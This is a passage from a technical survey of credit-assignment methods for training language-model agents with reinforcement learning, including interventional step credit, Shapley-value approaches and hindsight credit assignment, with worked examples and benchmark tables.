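Reading a model's attention changes nothing in the model, so it can't show whether changing a step would have changed the answer. Editing the step's text is also unreliable, because the model may repair the damage if it rewrites the later steps, and the later steps may repeat the missing information if they are kept. Interventional Step Credit avoids both problems by changing the weights and leaving the text alone.

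Li, Bai and colleagues compared interventional credit with *ATTNPO*'s attention scores by deleting the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct solutions. When they deleted a large share of the steps, the model kept more of its accuracy if they had chosen the steps by interventional credit. In another test, suppressing high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than suppressing low-credit ones. Accuracy on unrelated problems was similar in both cases, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference.

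Altering the model separately for every step takes a lot of compute, so the researchers did this for 1,000 solutions and trained a smaller model to predict which steps belong in the top 40%. During reinforcement learning, low-credit steps in correct solutions get less reinforcement, and high-credit steps are exempt from the length penalty. The researchers call this training method IGPO, but it is unrelated to the information-gain method of the same name.

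| 7-billion-parameter model | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 69.4% | 6,557 |
| Length penalty without step credit | 73.7% | 4,233 |
| *ATTNPO* | 73.1% | 2,922 |
| Interventional credit | 73.9% | 2,491 |

Compared with the length penalty alone, step credit made the solutions much shorter but barely changed accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with interventional credit was 1.1 points more accurate than one trained with *ATTNPO* but used slightly more tokens.

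The score can also misassign credit. It ignores the direction of the change, so a step that leads the model towards a wrong answer can score as high as one that corrects an error. It measures confidence in an early answer, which may be wrong, rather than the chance of success.

Applying the method to agents raises a further difficulty, because Li, Bai and colleagues tested it only on reasoning within a single response. An agent's search matters mostly because of what the environment returns, but the method measures confidence before that reply arrives. It could therefore give very little credit to a search that turned up a decisive and unexpected fact.

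## Credit as a fair share: Shapley values

When steps succeed or fail only in combination, measuring each one separately gives misleading totals. In the shopping episode, the effects of deleting single steps added up to 3, although the return was 1. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, describes the same difficulty for a team in which every member is essential. The team loses everything if any one member leaves, so it can't give each member the amount it would lose without them.

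The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Suppose the players join the team one at a time, and each adds something to what the team can earn. A player's Shapley value is the average amount that player adds, over all possible joining orders. To divide the outcome of an episode, researchers treat its steps as the players.

### The formula and its axioms

Let $v(S)$ be the expected outcome when the steps in the set $S$ stay as they were and the others are removed. With $n$ steps, the Shapley value of step $i$ is

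$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The sum covers every set $S$ of steps that leaves out $i$. The fraction is the share of the $n!$ orders in which exactly the steps in $S$ come before $i$.

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lists four axioms, and only this formula satisfies all of them. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the difference in outcome between keeping every step and keeping none. Nullity gives zero to a step that doesn't change the outcome, whichever other steps are present. Symmetry gives equal values to two steps that always add the same amount. Linearity requires that when the outcome is a weighted sum of two scores, such as tests passed and code quality, a step's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits for each score.

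The uniqueness result is the main argument for Shapley values, because anyone who prefers another division has to give up one of the axioms. An even split violates nullity, and crediting each step with the effect of deleting it violates efficiency. But the axioms apply only once someone has defined $v$, and they don't specify what removing a step should mean.

### A failure that takes two mistakes

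Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and in this run both did. We remove a step by re-drawing it, which means letting the agent choose again from its policy. A re-drawn step goes wrong with probability 0.3, independently of the other step.

| Original steps kept | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.09 |
| One | 0.3 |
| Both | 1 |

There are only two orders. A step that comes first raises the chance of failure from 0.09 to 0.3, and a step that comes second raises it from 0.3 to 1. Each step's value is therefore

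$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.3 - 0.09) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.3) = 0.455$$

The two values add up to 0.91, which is how much the two original steps together raised the chance of failure.

Simpler measures do not add up to this total. Re-drawing one step while keeping the other original mistake gives each step an effect of 0.7. The sum, 1.4, is too high because it counts the whole interaction once for each step. Measuring each step while the other is re-drawn gives 0.21 per step, and the sum of 0.42 is too low because the re-drawn step usually does not repeat its mistake.

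Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, tested a sampling method on a simulated run with this structure and a third, irrelevant step. The estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two mistakes and about 0 for the third step, with a total of 0.909. The total is weak evidence that the method works, because it adds steps one at a time and the changes in each order must sum to the difference between keeping every step and keeping none. The nearly equal split is better evidence, but this case is easy because Shah pairs each random order with its reverse. When steps interact only two at a time, one such pair of orders gives the exact answer apart from noise in the runs.

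The values also depend on how often the agent makes these mistakes. If a re-drawn step went wrong nine times in ten, the run would fail 81% of the time with both steps re-drawn, and each mistake would get only 0.095. Mistakes that the agent nearly always makes get little blame, because re-drawing the steps would usually repeat them.

### What it means to remove a step

Researchers also remove a step without re-drawing it, by deleting its text, masking its content while leaving its place in the record, or substituting a default action. Each method compares the step with a different baseline. If a removed step in the example above defaulted to the correct action, the run would fail only when both original mistakes stayed, so each mistake would get 0.5.

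*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows how strongly credit depends on the choice of replacement actions in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent collects a key, opens a door and reaches a goal in 13 steps. When random actions replaced the removed ones, the 13 steps got nearly equal credit, because every step had to be right. When the replacements came from a navigator that takes the shortest path and ignores walls, the steps after the door got almost no credit, because the navigator would have taken them anyway. The credit went to picking up the key, opening the door and the earlier moves that the navigator would have got wrong.

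Removal is harder for language agents because later steps usually depend on earlier ones. If we delete the shopping agent's search but keep its click on a search result, the click refers to a page that never opened. Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose a remedy for teams of language models. They would replay the record up to the removed agent's first turn, then have the remaining agents write new messages. The removed agent would do nothing, or a frozen model would answer in its place. The proposal is purely theoretical so far.

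For a single agent, Shah holds the kept steps at their original actions even after re-drawing an earlier action. Li, Lee and Bareinboim keep an original action only if the agent arrives in the same state, and otherwise let the agent choose again. This avoids actions that make no sense in context. But if the agent's state is its whole history, changing one action changes every later state, so the agent chooses every later action again.

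Suppose re-drawing a step never reproduces the original history. A step then has its original effect only if all earlier steps also stay in place. The change in the chance of success at step $k$ therefore needs steps 1 to $k$ together, and the Shapley value divides it equally among them:

$$\phi_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \frac{\Delta_k}{k}$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change at step $k$. The successful shopping episode gets these values:

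| Step | Change in chance of success | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Searches well | +0.2 | +0.275 |
| Opens a wrong product | −0.3 | +0.075 |
| Goes back, opens the right one | +0.6 | +0.225 |
| Buys | +0.1 | +0.025 |

Both columns add up to 0.6, but the wrong click now gets positive credit. The Shapley value gives it part of the credit for the recovery, which could happen only from the wrong page, and assigns half of the click's harm to the search.

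Later changes average out to zero over many episodes, so the wrong click's credit averages −0.15, which is half of its advantage. In general, the credit for step $t$ averages its advantage divided by $t$. This has the right sign, but at the fiftieth step it is only one fiftieth of the advantage. Li, Lee and Bareinboim state that their credit leaves the average policy gradient unchanged, but in this example the gradient changes. Giving every step the sum of all the Shapley values would restore the gradient, but that sum is the return minus a baseline, so every step would again get the same credit.

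### Phrases as players

*SCAR* applies Shapley values to chatbot training. Its players are the parts of a single response rather than an agent's turns. These parts are single tokens in short texts, grammatical phrases in medium-length ones and sentences in long ones.

To value a set of parts, SCAR keeps them in their original order, fills the gaps with empty spaces and scores the result with the reward model. The blanks are a practical approximation of the paper's ideal method, which is to have the chatbot write new text for the gaps and average the scores. To reduce the number of scores needed, SCAR groups the parts into a tree and usually adds or removes whole groups. This gives a related quantity, the Owen value, and the number of scores grows with the square of the number of parts instead of doubling with each added part.

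In one example, a film review calls some scenes disturbing to sit through but the story powerful and moving. SCAR gives "moving" a credit of +4.0 and gives negative credit to words in the complaint. Attention-based credit can't be negative. The table shows average test rewards.

| Task | Score at the end | Even split | SCAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 9.27 |
| Summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 4.35 |
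| Following instructions | 6.93 | 6.17 | 7.31 |

Language-model judges also preferred responses from models trained with SCAR to those from models trained with attention-based credit, in 60.3% of comparisons for summaries and 54.9% for instructions. SCAR's extra scoring takes time, and on summaries, SCAR with tokens as players achieved less reward per GPU-hour than attention-based credit. SCAR with phrases as players achieved more than either. This comparison used one run of each method.

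SCAR needs a scorer that can meaningfully evaluate text with parts missing. The paper acknowledges that a rule that checks only a final answer can't do this. A coding agent's tests are an example, since a patch with missing lines will usually fail them. SCAR also has the same timing problem as attention-based credit, because a phrase's value depends on words written after it.

### Instructions as players

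*SkillShapley* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides credit among the parts of a skill, a file of written instructions that an agent follows for a type of task. The method deletes blocks of instructions, has the agent attempt the task with what remains, and measures how often it succeeds. Deletion makes more sense here than in a finished episode, because the agent reads the shortened file before it acts and can adapt to it.

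Liu and colleagues tested every possible combination of blocks in three skills. The skills had 9, 10 and 11 blocks, which gave 512, 1,024 and 2,048 versions, and the agent attempted three test problems with each version. In a skill for repairing factory schedules, a block on when to consider another machine received a credit of +0.116. In a skill for filling in letter templates, a sentence explaining why Word splits up placeholder text received −0.019. The researchers found that the most valuable blocks usually contain instructions for a particular condition, while the least valuable often contain correct background that doesn't affect the agent's next decision.

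Shapley values ranked the blocks more clearly than leave-one-out scores, which compare the full skill with the skill minus one block. With three test problems, a success rate can take only four values, so many leave-one-out scores tied. Shapley values average hundreds of comparisons, and some of their advantage may come from using more data. Removing the blocks with the highest Shapley values also lowered success fastest, but Liu and colleagues measured this with the same results they had used to calculate the values, which favours Shapley values.

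Their sampling method, BAES, chooses new combinations that differ by one block from many it has already tested, so each new result allows several comparisons. In a pilot with ten blocks, 99 versions gave 206 comparisons, against 130 for ordinary sampling. The budget was three times the square of the number of blocks, so the largest skill had a budget of 363 versions instead of 2,048. The same rule would require 7,500 versions for fifty blocks.

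Liu and colleagues warn that Shapley values can mislead when a task works like an assembly line. If removing any stage stops the whole line, a routine stage can get a large value because of its position. Agent episodes often have this structure.

### Sub-agents as players

SHARP, the method in *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), trains a planner that hands subtasks to worker agents. The paper gives the full Shapley formula and then, because of its cost, replaces it with one difference per worker:

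$$\text{credit}_m = R(\tau) - R(\tau^{\setminus m})$$

Here $\tau^{\setminus m}$ is the episode with worker $m$'s contribution masked. Despite the method's name, this is a leave-one-out score. It corresponds to the 0.7 in the two-mistake example and doesn't satisfy efficiency. For example, two workers each get the full reward if success needs both of them, but each gets nothing if they find the same fact, because the other's copy remains. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that when several attempts follow the same line of reasoning, Shapley values instead divide its value equally among them. Zhang lists two other methods for language models, C3 and CCPO, that use leave-one-out comparisons without presenting them as Shapley values.

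In one of SHARP's examples, the question is what percentage of the world's Jews were Ashkenazi in 1931. A worker's search returned the correct figure, 92%. When that reply was masked, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker got credit. In another example, the question is which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties did not yet exist. SHARP classes this worker as harmful because, without its reply, the planner named the Democratic-Republicans, which scored higher. Neither leave-one-out scores nor Shapley values can correct for an outcome measure that penalizes the better answer.

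SHARP combines this credit with a shared reward for the final answer and a small reward for valid tool calls. The planner's credit is proportional to the average of its workers' credits, with negative ones counted as zero. Accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, changed as follows:

| Who receives individual credit | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 47.00% |
| Planner only | 47.60% |
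| Workers only | 48.00% |
| Both | 50.76% |

The full gain is seven or eight questions on a 200-question test. Over four benchmarks, SHARP averaged 32.56, compared with 30.81 for the best competing method. The masked runs increased the time per training batch from 684 to 1,345 seconds, although the trained agents used about 9% fewer tokens. After training, masking a worker lowered the score for 13% of workers and raised it for 4%. The rest received zero credit, which could mean that they were useless or that another worker had found the same thing.

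### The cost of trying every combination

Calculating Shapley values exactly for $n$ steps requires evaluating $2^n$ combinations, or about $10^{15}$ for a fifty-step episode. The usual alternative is to estimate them by adding the steps one at a time in random orders. With 100 orders and one run per combination, a fifty-step episode still takes about 5,000 runs. If success and failure are about equally likely, each value has a standard error of around 0.07, which is as large as the upper end of the typical range for a step's effect in an episode of that length. Tools that send emails or spend money also need simulated versions, and Shah's demonstrations use only simulated tools.

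Researchers have tried to avoid this much computation in several ways. Li, Lee and Bareinboim use each sampled combination to update the values of all the steps at once, and favour combinations that remove very few steps or nearly all of them, since these have the most weight in the formula. Other researchers train a network to predict the outcome of each combination, but *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this approach notoriously unstable and proposes learning values that satisfy the axioms directly.

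In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) use a language model to trace each point in the final answer back to the messages that supplied it. They avoid reruns because, they argue, a rerun changes the messages that later agents see, so the credit may describe a different conversation from the one that took place. Suppose agent B finds the key evidence, agent E writes the answer from it, and three other agents produce background, a paraphrase and a summary that E doesn't use. B and E then get half the credit each. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this method took 85.7% fewer calls to the model than testing every combination, and the two methods' rankings had a correlation of 0.814.

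This measures who supplied the content of the answer, which may differ from how much the outcome would have changed without them. Without B, another agent might have found the same evidence. Jiang and colleagues report cases where an agent contributed little content but disrupting that agent did a lot of damage.

### Unnatural combinations and ignored order

Many of the combinations in a Shapley calculation could never occur. In Frye and colleagues' census example, mixing two people's features can produce a husband who has never married. A model's prediction for such a person means little. The same concern applies to SCAR's sentences with gaps and to purchases made from pages the agent never visited. Frye and colleagues propose filling in missing features with values that fit the ones kept. Re-drawing steps from the agent's policy is similar, but a later step that is kept fixed may not fit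 the new events before it.

The formula also gives equal weight to orders in which the purchase comes before the search. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is too strict when one event is known to cause another, so they drop it. Any weighting of the orders then satisfies the other three axioms, so the user can count only the orders that put causes before effects. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes the resulting family, called random-order values. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) uses an earlier version from 1992, in which some players can join only after others.

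The steps of an episode have only one order in time. If we use that order and re-draw everything after the steps already added, step $t$ gets

$$\phi_t = v(\{1,\dots,t\}) - v(\{1,\dots,t-1\})$$

This is the change in expected return at step $t$, the quantity RUDDER estimates. It needs only $n+1$ values instead of $2^n$. The wrong click gets −0.3 again. In the two-mistake example, the first mistake gets 0.21 and the second gets 0.7, which still add up to 0.91.

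Taking time order into account can greatly change how Shapley values assign credit. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second brain recordings with 178 time points. Ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the recording. Time-ordered values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 points because later points added little new information.

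Whether the second mistake should get more than three times the blame of the first depends on the purpose. The time-ordered value is more useful for training, because 0.7 is how much worse the second action was than the policy's average action at that point. An equal split may make more sense for someone deciding which of two equally serious faults to fix.

### Is a fair share a causal effect?

A deeper objection is that the axioms describe how to divide a payment fairly, not what caused the outcome. The possible experiments on the two-mistake run would measure effects of 0.21 and 0.7. The Shapley value is their average, 0.455, which no experiment would measure.

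Li, Lee and Bareinboim answer that the Shapley value becomes causal if each combination of actions is evaluated with a counterfactual run. Each difference in the formula is then the effect of an intervention, and an action that affects nothing gets zero credit. They also reuse the random events of the original run wherever the situation is the same, which helps separate skill from luck. In their 100-step test task, the first action leads either to a branch where the last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss decides it. Their method correctly gave the last action zero credit on the coin-toss branch. Several existing methods learned the task at least as well when rewards had no noise, but theirs did better than all ten methods in the comparison when noise was substantial.

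In a second task, the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while turning down immediate rewards. Only their method, combined with replay of the most important stretches of past episodes, learned reliably when the task required more than ten choices. It needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall, because it used 16 counterfactual runs per episode. Both tasks are far smaller than those language agents perform.

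Their reply shows that Shapley values can be averages of causal effects, but such an average may still be a poor guide to what the agent should do differently. In the shopping episode, the wrong click got positive credit because it was a cause of the recovery that followed, but the agent would have done better to open the right product.

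## Credit as a hindsight probability

Suppose the shopping agent opens the wrong product in half of the attempts that reach the results page, and that opening the right product first leads to success with probability 0.9. Of 100 such attempts, 50 open the wrong product and 15 of those succeed, while 50 open the right product and 45 of those succeed. The wrong click appears in 50% of the attempts but only 25% of the 60 successes, so learning that an attempt succeeded lowers the probability that it included the wrong click.

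*Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) bases credit on how knowing the outcome changes the probability that the agent took an action. The action deserves credit for the outcome if that probability rises, and blame if it falls.

### From Bayes' rule to the advantage

The hindsight distribution, written $\eta(a_t \mid h_t, R)$ here, is the probability that the agent took action $a_t$ after history $h_t$, given that the episode ended with return $R$. Bayes' rule relates it to the policy:

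$$\frac{\eta(a_t \mid h_t, R)}{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)} = \frac{P(R \mid h_t, a_t)}{P(R \mid h_t)}$$

When the return is 0 or 1, this ratio for a success equals $Q/V$, the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. For the wrong click, the two sides are 0.25/0.5 and 0.3/0.6, which both equal 0.5.

The value before the action is the sum of all possible returns, each multiplied by its probability. Bayes' rule lets us rewrite this value as an average over only those episodes in which the agent took $a_t$:

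$$V(h_t) = \sum_R R\,P(R \mid h_t, a_t)\,\frac{P(R \mid h_t)}{P(R \mid h_t, a_t)} = \mathbb{E}\left[R\,\frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\eta(a_t \mid h_t, R)} \,\Big|\, h_t, a_t\right]$$

Subtracting this from $Q(h_t, a_t)$, the average return after the same action, gives the advantage:

$$A(h_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(1 - \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\eta(a_t \mid h_t, R)}\right) R \,\Big|\, h_t, a_t\right]$$

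The expression inside the expectation is the step's credit in one episode. The table shows this credit for the successful shopping episode. The policy probabilities are invented, but they fit the chances of success used so far. For example, from the wrong product's page, the agent goes back one time in three and otherwise buys the wrong product.

| Step | Policy probability | Hindsight probability | Credit in this success | Average credit |
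|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 0.2 | 0.3 | +1/3 | +0.2 |
| Opens a wrong product | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Goes back, opens the right one | 1/3 | 1 | +2/3 | +0.6 |
| Buys | 0.9 | 1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The four credits add up to 0.1, which matches neither the return of 1 nor the 0.6 rise in the chance of success. But they are right on average. Six in ten attempts that begin with this search succeed, and in those the search gets a credit of 1/3. The rest have a return of 0, so it gets no credit. Its average credit is 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2, which is its true advantage. The wrong click gets negative credit even though the episode succeeded, whereas GRPO gives it +0.6.

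Failed episodes contribute nothing here because the formula multiplies by a return of 0. If failures scored −1, the search would get a credit of +0.5 in a failed episode, since good searches are less common among failures.

### Where the formula breaks down

The derivation assumes that every return the agent might get is also possible after the action being credited. Buying the wrong product violates this assumption because it never leads to success. Its return is always 0, so its credit is 0, although its advantage is −0.3. Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023) warn in *Would I have gotten that reward?* that the return-based formula is biased in many environments of practical interest.

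Actions that rarely succeed cause a different problem. If an action lowers the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.01, it gets a credit of −49 in the 1% of episodes that succeed and 0 in the rest. The average of −0.49 is correct, but a single successful episode can produce a very large update.

The agent also has to learn the hindsight distribution. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a network to predict the action from the situation and the return. They expect this to be easier than predicting future states, because most agents have far fewer actions than states. Language agents don't have this advantage, because their actions are whole passages of text. The correct distribution also changes whenever the policy changes. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that developers therefore usually train the hindsight model only on the latest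 episodes and can't rely on stored ones.

For an agent that only succeeds or fails, the ratio is $Q/V$, so a perfect hindsight model provides no information that a perfect critic lacks. The approach helps only if the hindsight model is easier to learn than the critic.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also describe a version that conditions on a later state instead of the return. It multiplies each later reward by the hindsight ratio for the state where the reward arrived, which lets one episode update actions the agent didn't take. In one test, the agent can take a shortcut to the goal from every state in a chain. The state version estimated the shortcut's advantage well even when the agent seldom used the shortcut. In another test, the first action decides the final reward, and random rewards come in between. The state version performed best here, while the return version did about as well as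 an ordinary policy gradient because it had to learn the distribution of the noise. These tests had only a handful of states and two actions.

### Using the future to remove luck

*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard et al., 2020) uses hindsight to improve the baseline. The baseline can depend on what happened later in the episode, but only on information that is independent of the action being evaluated.

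Suppose the right product is in stock on half of all days, and the agent succeeds 80% of the time on those days and never on the others. Its overall chance of success is 0.4, so with an ordinary baseline, a failure on an out-of-stock day gives every action −0.4. A baseline that takes the stock into account is 0 on out-of-stock days, so actions get no negative credit for a failure that no action could have prevented. When the product is in stock, this baseline is 0.8, and a success gives +0.2 instead of +0.6. The average gradient stays the same because the agent's choices don't affect the stock.

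Without the independence condition, the baseline could use the order confirmation. It would then be 1 after every success and 0 after every failure, so no action would get any credit. In most tasks nobody knows in advance which later events an action doesn't affect, so the method has to learn a summary of the future that contains no information about the action.

### COCOA: would the reward have come anyway?

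Meulemans and colleagues found a serious flaw in the state version of hindsight credit. If a later state reveals which actions led to it, the hindsight probability is 1 for each action the agent took and 0 for all others, so the update is identical to one that uses the raw return. A language agent is an extreme case, because its history records every action it took.

Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), conditions on the reward itself, or on a description of the object that provided it. For a rewarding outcome $u$, the contribution of action $a$ in state $s$ is

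$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{\sum_{k \ge 1} P(U_{t+k} = u \mid s, a)}{\sum_{k \ge 1} P(U_{t+k} = u \mid s)} - 1 = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

The coefficient is 0 if taking the action leaves the agent just as likely to get the reward as following its policy would. On the results page, the coefficient for success is −0.5 for the wrong product and +0.5 for the right one. COCOA applies the coefficients to every available action, so an episode that succeeds despite the wrong click also encourages the right click, which the agent didn't make. Despite its name, the coefficient compares averages over many episodes and doesn't show what would have happened in a particular one.

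Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA in a corridor where an agent must pick up a key to open a door later. As they increased the distance between the key and the door, COCOA still performed well, while the original hindsight method and the usual baselines got worse. In small environments, they also calculated the true policy gradient and found that COCOA's estimates had less bias and variance, which is stronger evidence about the credit than a higher score would be. They also built a tree of states and controlled how much each state revealed about earlier actions. When the states revealed everything, the original hindsight method's estimates were as noisy as those from the raw return.

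Ramesh and colleagues later found that COCOA filters noise out of later rewards but not out of the reward that immediately follows an action. They built a 50-step task in which only the first action matters and every step except the last pays a random reward. COCOA learned this task slowly even with a perfect hindsight model. Their version, R-HCA, which also applies the hindsight ratio to immediate rewards, learned much faster.

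Their other experiments suggest when hindsight helps. In a game of catching falling fruit with a paddle, R-HCA beat an ordinary critic when the agent had to commit early and the rewards in between were very noisy. When the noise was low, the critic did better in nearly every setting. In Lunar Lander, a standard test with frequent informative rewards, all the hindsight methods fell far behind. A language agent with a single score at the end has a long delay but no noisy rewards in between, so it may gain less from hindsight than these results suggest.

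### HCAPO: telling the model that it succeeded

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, avoid training a separate hindsight model. Their method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the agent's prompt and measures how probable the agent's own model then finds each action it took. Other methods ask a language model for a verdict on each step, but HCAPO only reads off these probabilities:

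$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5\,|a_t|}\sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, h_t, \text{outcome})\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t)}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k} \pi_{\text{hind}}(a_k)}$$

Here $y_1, y_2, \dots$ are the tokens of action $a_t$, and $|a_t|$ is their number. HCAPO limits $\rho_t$ to between 0.8 and 1.2 and multiplies it by the discounted return. It then normalizes the result within the group and adds it to the GRPO credit. Scoring existing text is much faster than generating it, so the scoring takes only 8.3% of training time.

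The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model. GiGPO is an earlier method that compares actions taken from the same state of the environment.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

Averaging each step's hindsight value with the next step's raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. Tan and colleagues added this smoothing because the model readily identified the final cleaning of an object as useful but sometimes gave low scores to the walking and opening that made it possible. The smoothing made almost no difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

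HCAPO clearly beats GRPO, but its ratio differs from the one in the theory. The theory divides an action's hindsight probability by the policy's probability of the same action, whereas HCAPO divides it by the average hindsight score of all the actions in the episode. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that an action's hindsight probabilities, averaged over all possible outcomes, give its policy probability. That is true, but HCAPO averages over actions instead of outcomes. The next table shows the effect on the shopping episode, assuming perfect hindsight probabilities and actions of one token each.

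| Step | Ratio in the theory | HCAPO's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Searches well | 1.5 | 0.89 |
| Opens a wrong product | 0.5 | 0.86 |
| Goes back, opens the right one | 3.0 | 1.13 |
| Buys | 1.11 | 1.13 |

The good search and the wrong click get almost the same ratio, and the routine purchase gets as high a ratio as the recovery. The score mostly reflects how predictable an action is once the model is given the outcome. HCAPO also sets negative corrections to zero in successful attempts, so the wrong click keeps all of its uniform credit. In failed attempts the return is 0, so multiplying it by the ratio still gives 0.

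The ablation doesn't show how much the hindsight scores matter. As Tan and colleagues raised the weight of the hindsight term from 0 to 0.2, 0.5 and 1, the smaller model's success on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 79.7%, 84.4% and 87.0%. But this term also contains the discount, which favours attempts that finish sooner, and the result at zero weight is the GRPO figure from the GiGPO paper. On WebShop, HCAPO's attempts averaged about 5.8 steps, against 7.8 for GRPO. Tan and colleagues attribute this to HCAPO pruning redundant actions, but the discount could explain part of it. A run that kept the discount but set every ratio to 1 would separate the effect of the discount from that of the hindsight scores.

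### HISR: filling in the missing action

*HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a hindsight model, a language model that restores one hidden agent response in a recorded episode from everything before and after it. The importance of a response is the hindsight model's probability for it divided by the policy's, averaged over the tokens on a logarithmic scale.

HISR uses this ratio indirectly, to weight scores from a progress estimator. GPT-4o first groups the turns into segments that each serve one sub-goal. The estimator, which is similar to SPA-RL's, scores each segment, and HISR multiplies that score by the total importance of the segment's turns. In one ALFWorld episode, the agent had to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. The estimator gave 0.68 to the last segment, when the agent put the bowl away, and 0.12 to finding it. Weighting by importance changed these scores to 0.59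 and 0.21.

| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HISR | 83.6 | 59.1 | 69.1 |
| Without hindsight ratios | 80.6 | 55.1 | 63.7 |
| Without segments | 82.1 | 57.9 | 69.1 |
| Without either | 78.4 | 53.4 | 63.7 |

The 3-point difference on ALFWorld amounts to only four of the 134 tasks. The WebShop result is clearer, because HISR uses single turns there and the whole 5.4-point gain comes from the hindsight ratios.

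HISR divides by the right quantity, but its hindsight model has too much information. After one action in the bowl episode, the environment returns "You pick up the bowl 1 from the fridge 1." This line reveals the action, whether or not it was useful. The hindsight probability is then close to 1, and the ratio mainly measures how unlikely the action was under the policy. Meulemans and colleagues found the same flaw in the state version. An unlikely action may well be decisive, which could explain why the ratios help, but an unlikely mistake also gets a high ratio.

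Lu and colleagues also keep the hindsight model frozen while the policy changes. They acknowledge that this may limit the method and suggest training both together.

### Is a prompted probability a hindsight probability?

In the theory, a hindsight probability is how often this agent took this action in the episodes that ended this way, so it must satisfy conditions that researchers can check. Its average over success and failure must equal the policy's probability. The wrong click has a hindsight probability of 0.25 after a success and 0.875 after a failure, which gives an average of 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.875 = 0.5. The ratio for a success must also equal $Q/V$, which researchers can measure by continuing the episode many times from before and after the action.

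HCAPO's prompting doesn't ensure that either condition holds. If the agent can't tell which of two products is right, a note that the task succeeded doesn't help it find out, so the probability of the wrong click needn't fall from 0.5 to 0.25. If the note describes the product the agent bought, the probability will fall, but then it measures whether the action fits the description. A note about success may also make the model treat ordinary steps as obvious, a form of hindsight bias. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the added information makes the prompt somewhat unlike the text the model was trained on.

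Long actions make the comparison even harder. The exact ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, but HCAPO and HISR both average over tokens so that long responses don't get extreme scores. If a response of 100 tokens has a true ratio of 1.5, the average ratio per token is 1.004. Almost any change to the prompt could shift the token probabilities by more than 0.4%.

So a prompted probability is probably not the hindsight probability the theory requires, and the proof that credit is right on average doesn't apply to it. It could still be a useful score if it tends to be higher for better actions. The results for HCAPO and HISR are consistent with this, but they measure the trained agents' success, not the accuracy of the probabilities.

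### TreeHCA: using hindsight to choose where to branch

Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026) state that the score in *TreeHCA* is a proxy. They start from the exact ratio $Q/V$ and replace its logarithm with IGPO's information gain, which also reflects any luck in what the search returned.

TreeHCA uses this score mainly to decide where to collect more evidence. When a turn makes the correct answer noticeably less probable, the method goes back to the point before it, draws two alternative turns and runs their searches. It picks one at random, favouring the higher score, and continues it to the end. The original attempt also stays in the training data. In one example, the question is which team the basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. From the same search results, one branch immediately gave the wrong answer, the San Antonio Spurs, while the other searched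 again and found the correct one, the Oklahoma City Thunder.

TreeHCA samples promising turns more often than the policy would take them, so it gives them less weight when it averages the outcomes. Suppose the policy is equally likely to take either of two turns, with scores of 1 and 3. Sampling in proportion to the scores picks them 1/4 and 3/4 of the time, and weights of 2 and 2/3 bring both back to 1/2. This correction is exact for a fixed set of candidates, but only approximate in training, because the trees also contain the original attempts and grow in response to earlier scores.

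In TreeHCA, a turn's credit is the weighted average of the GRPO credits of all the branches that contain it. With a single branch, this is uniform credit. With many branches, the wrong click's credit would approach 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which is its average under uniform credit, rather than its advantage of −0.3. TreeHCA therefore mainly reduces noise and supplies alternatives from the same starting point.

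With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, TreeHCA answered 50.3% of multi-step questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for GRPO and 48.4% for AT²PO, a method that branches where the model is uncertain. It took 11% more training time than AT²PO. Mukherjee and colleagues also varied the parts of the method separately, using a 4-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA:

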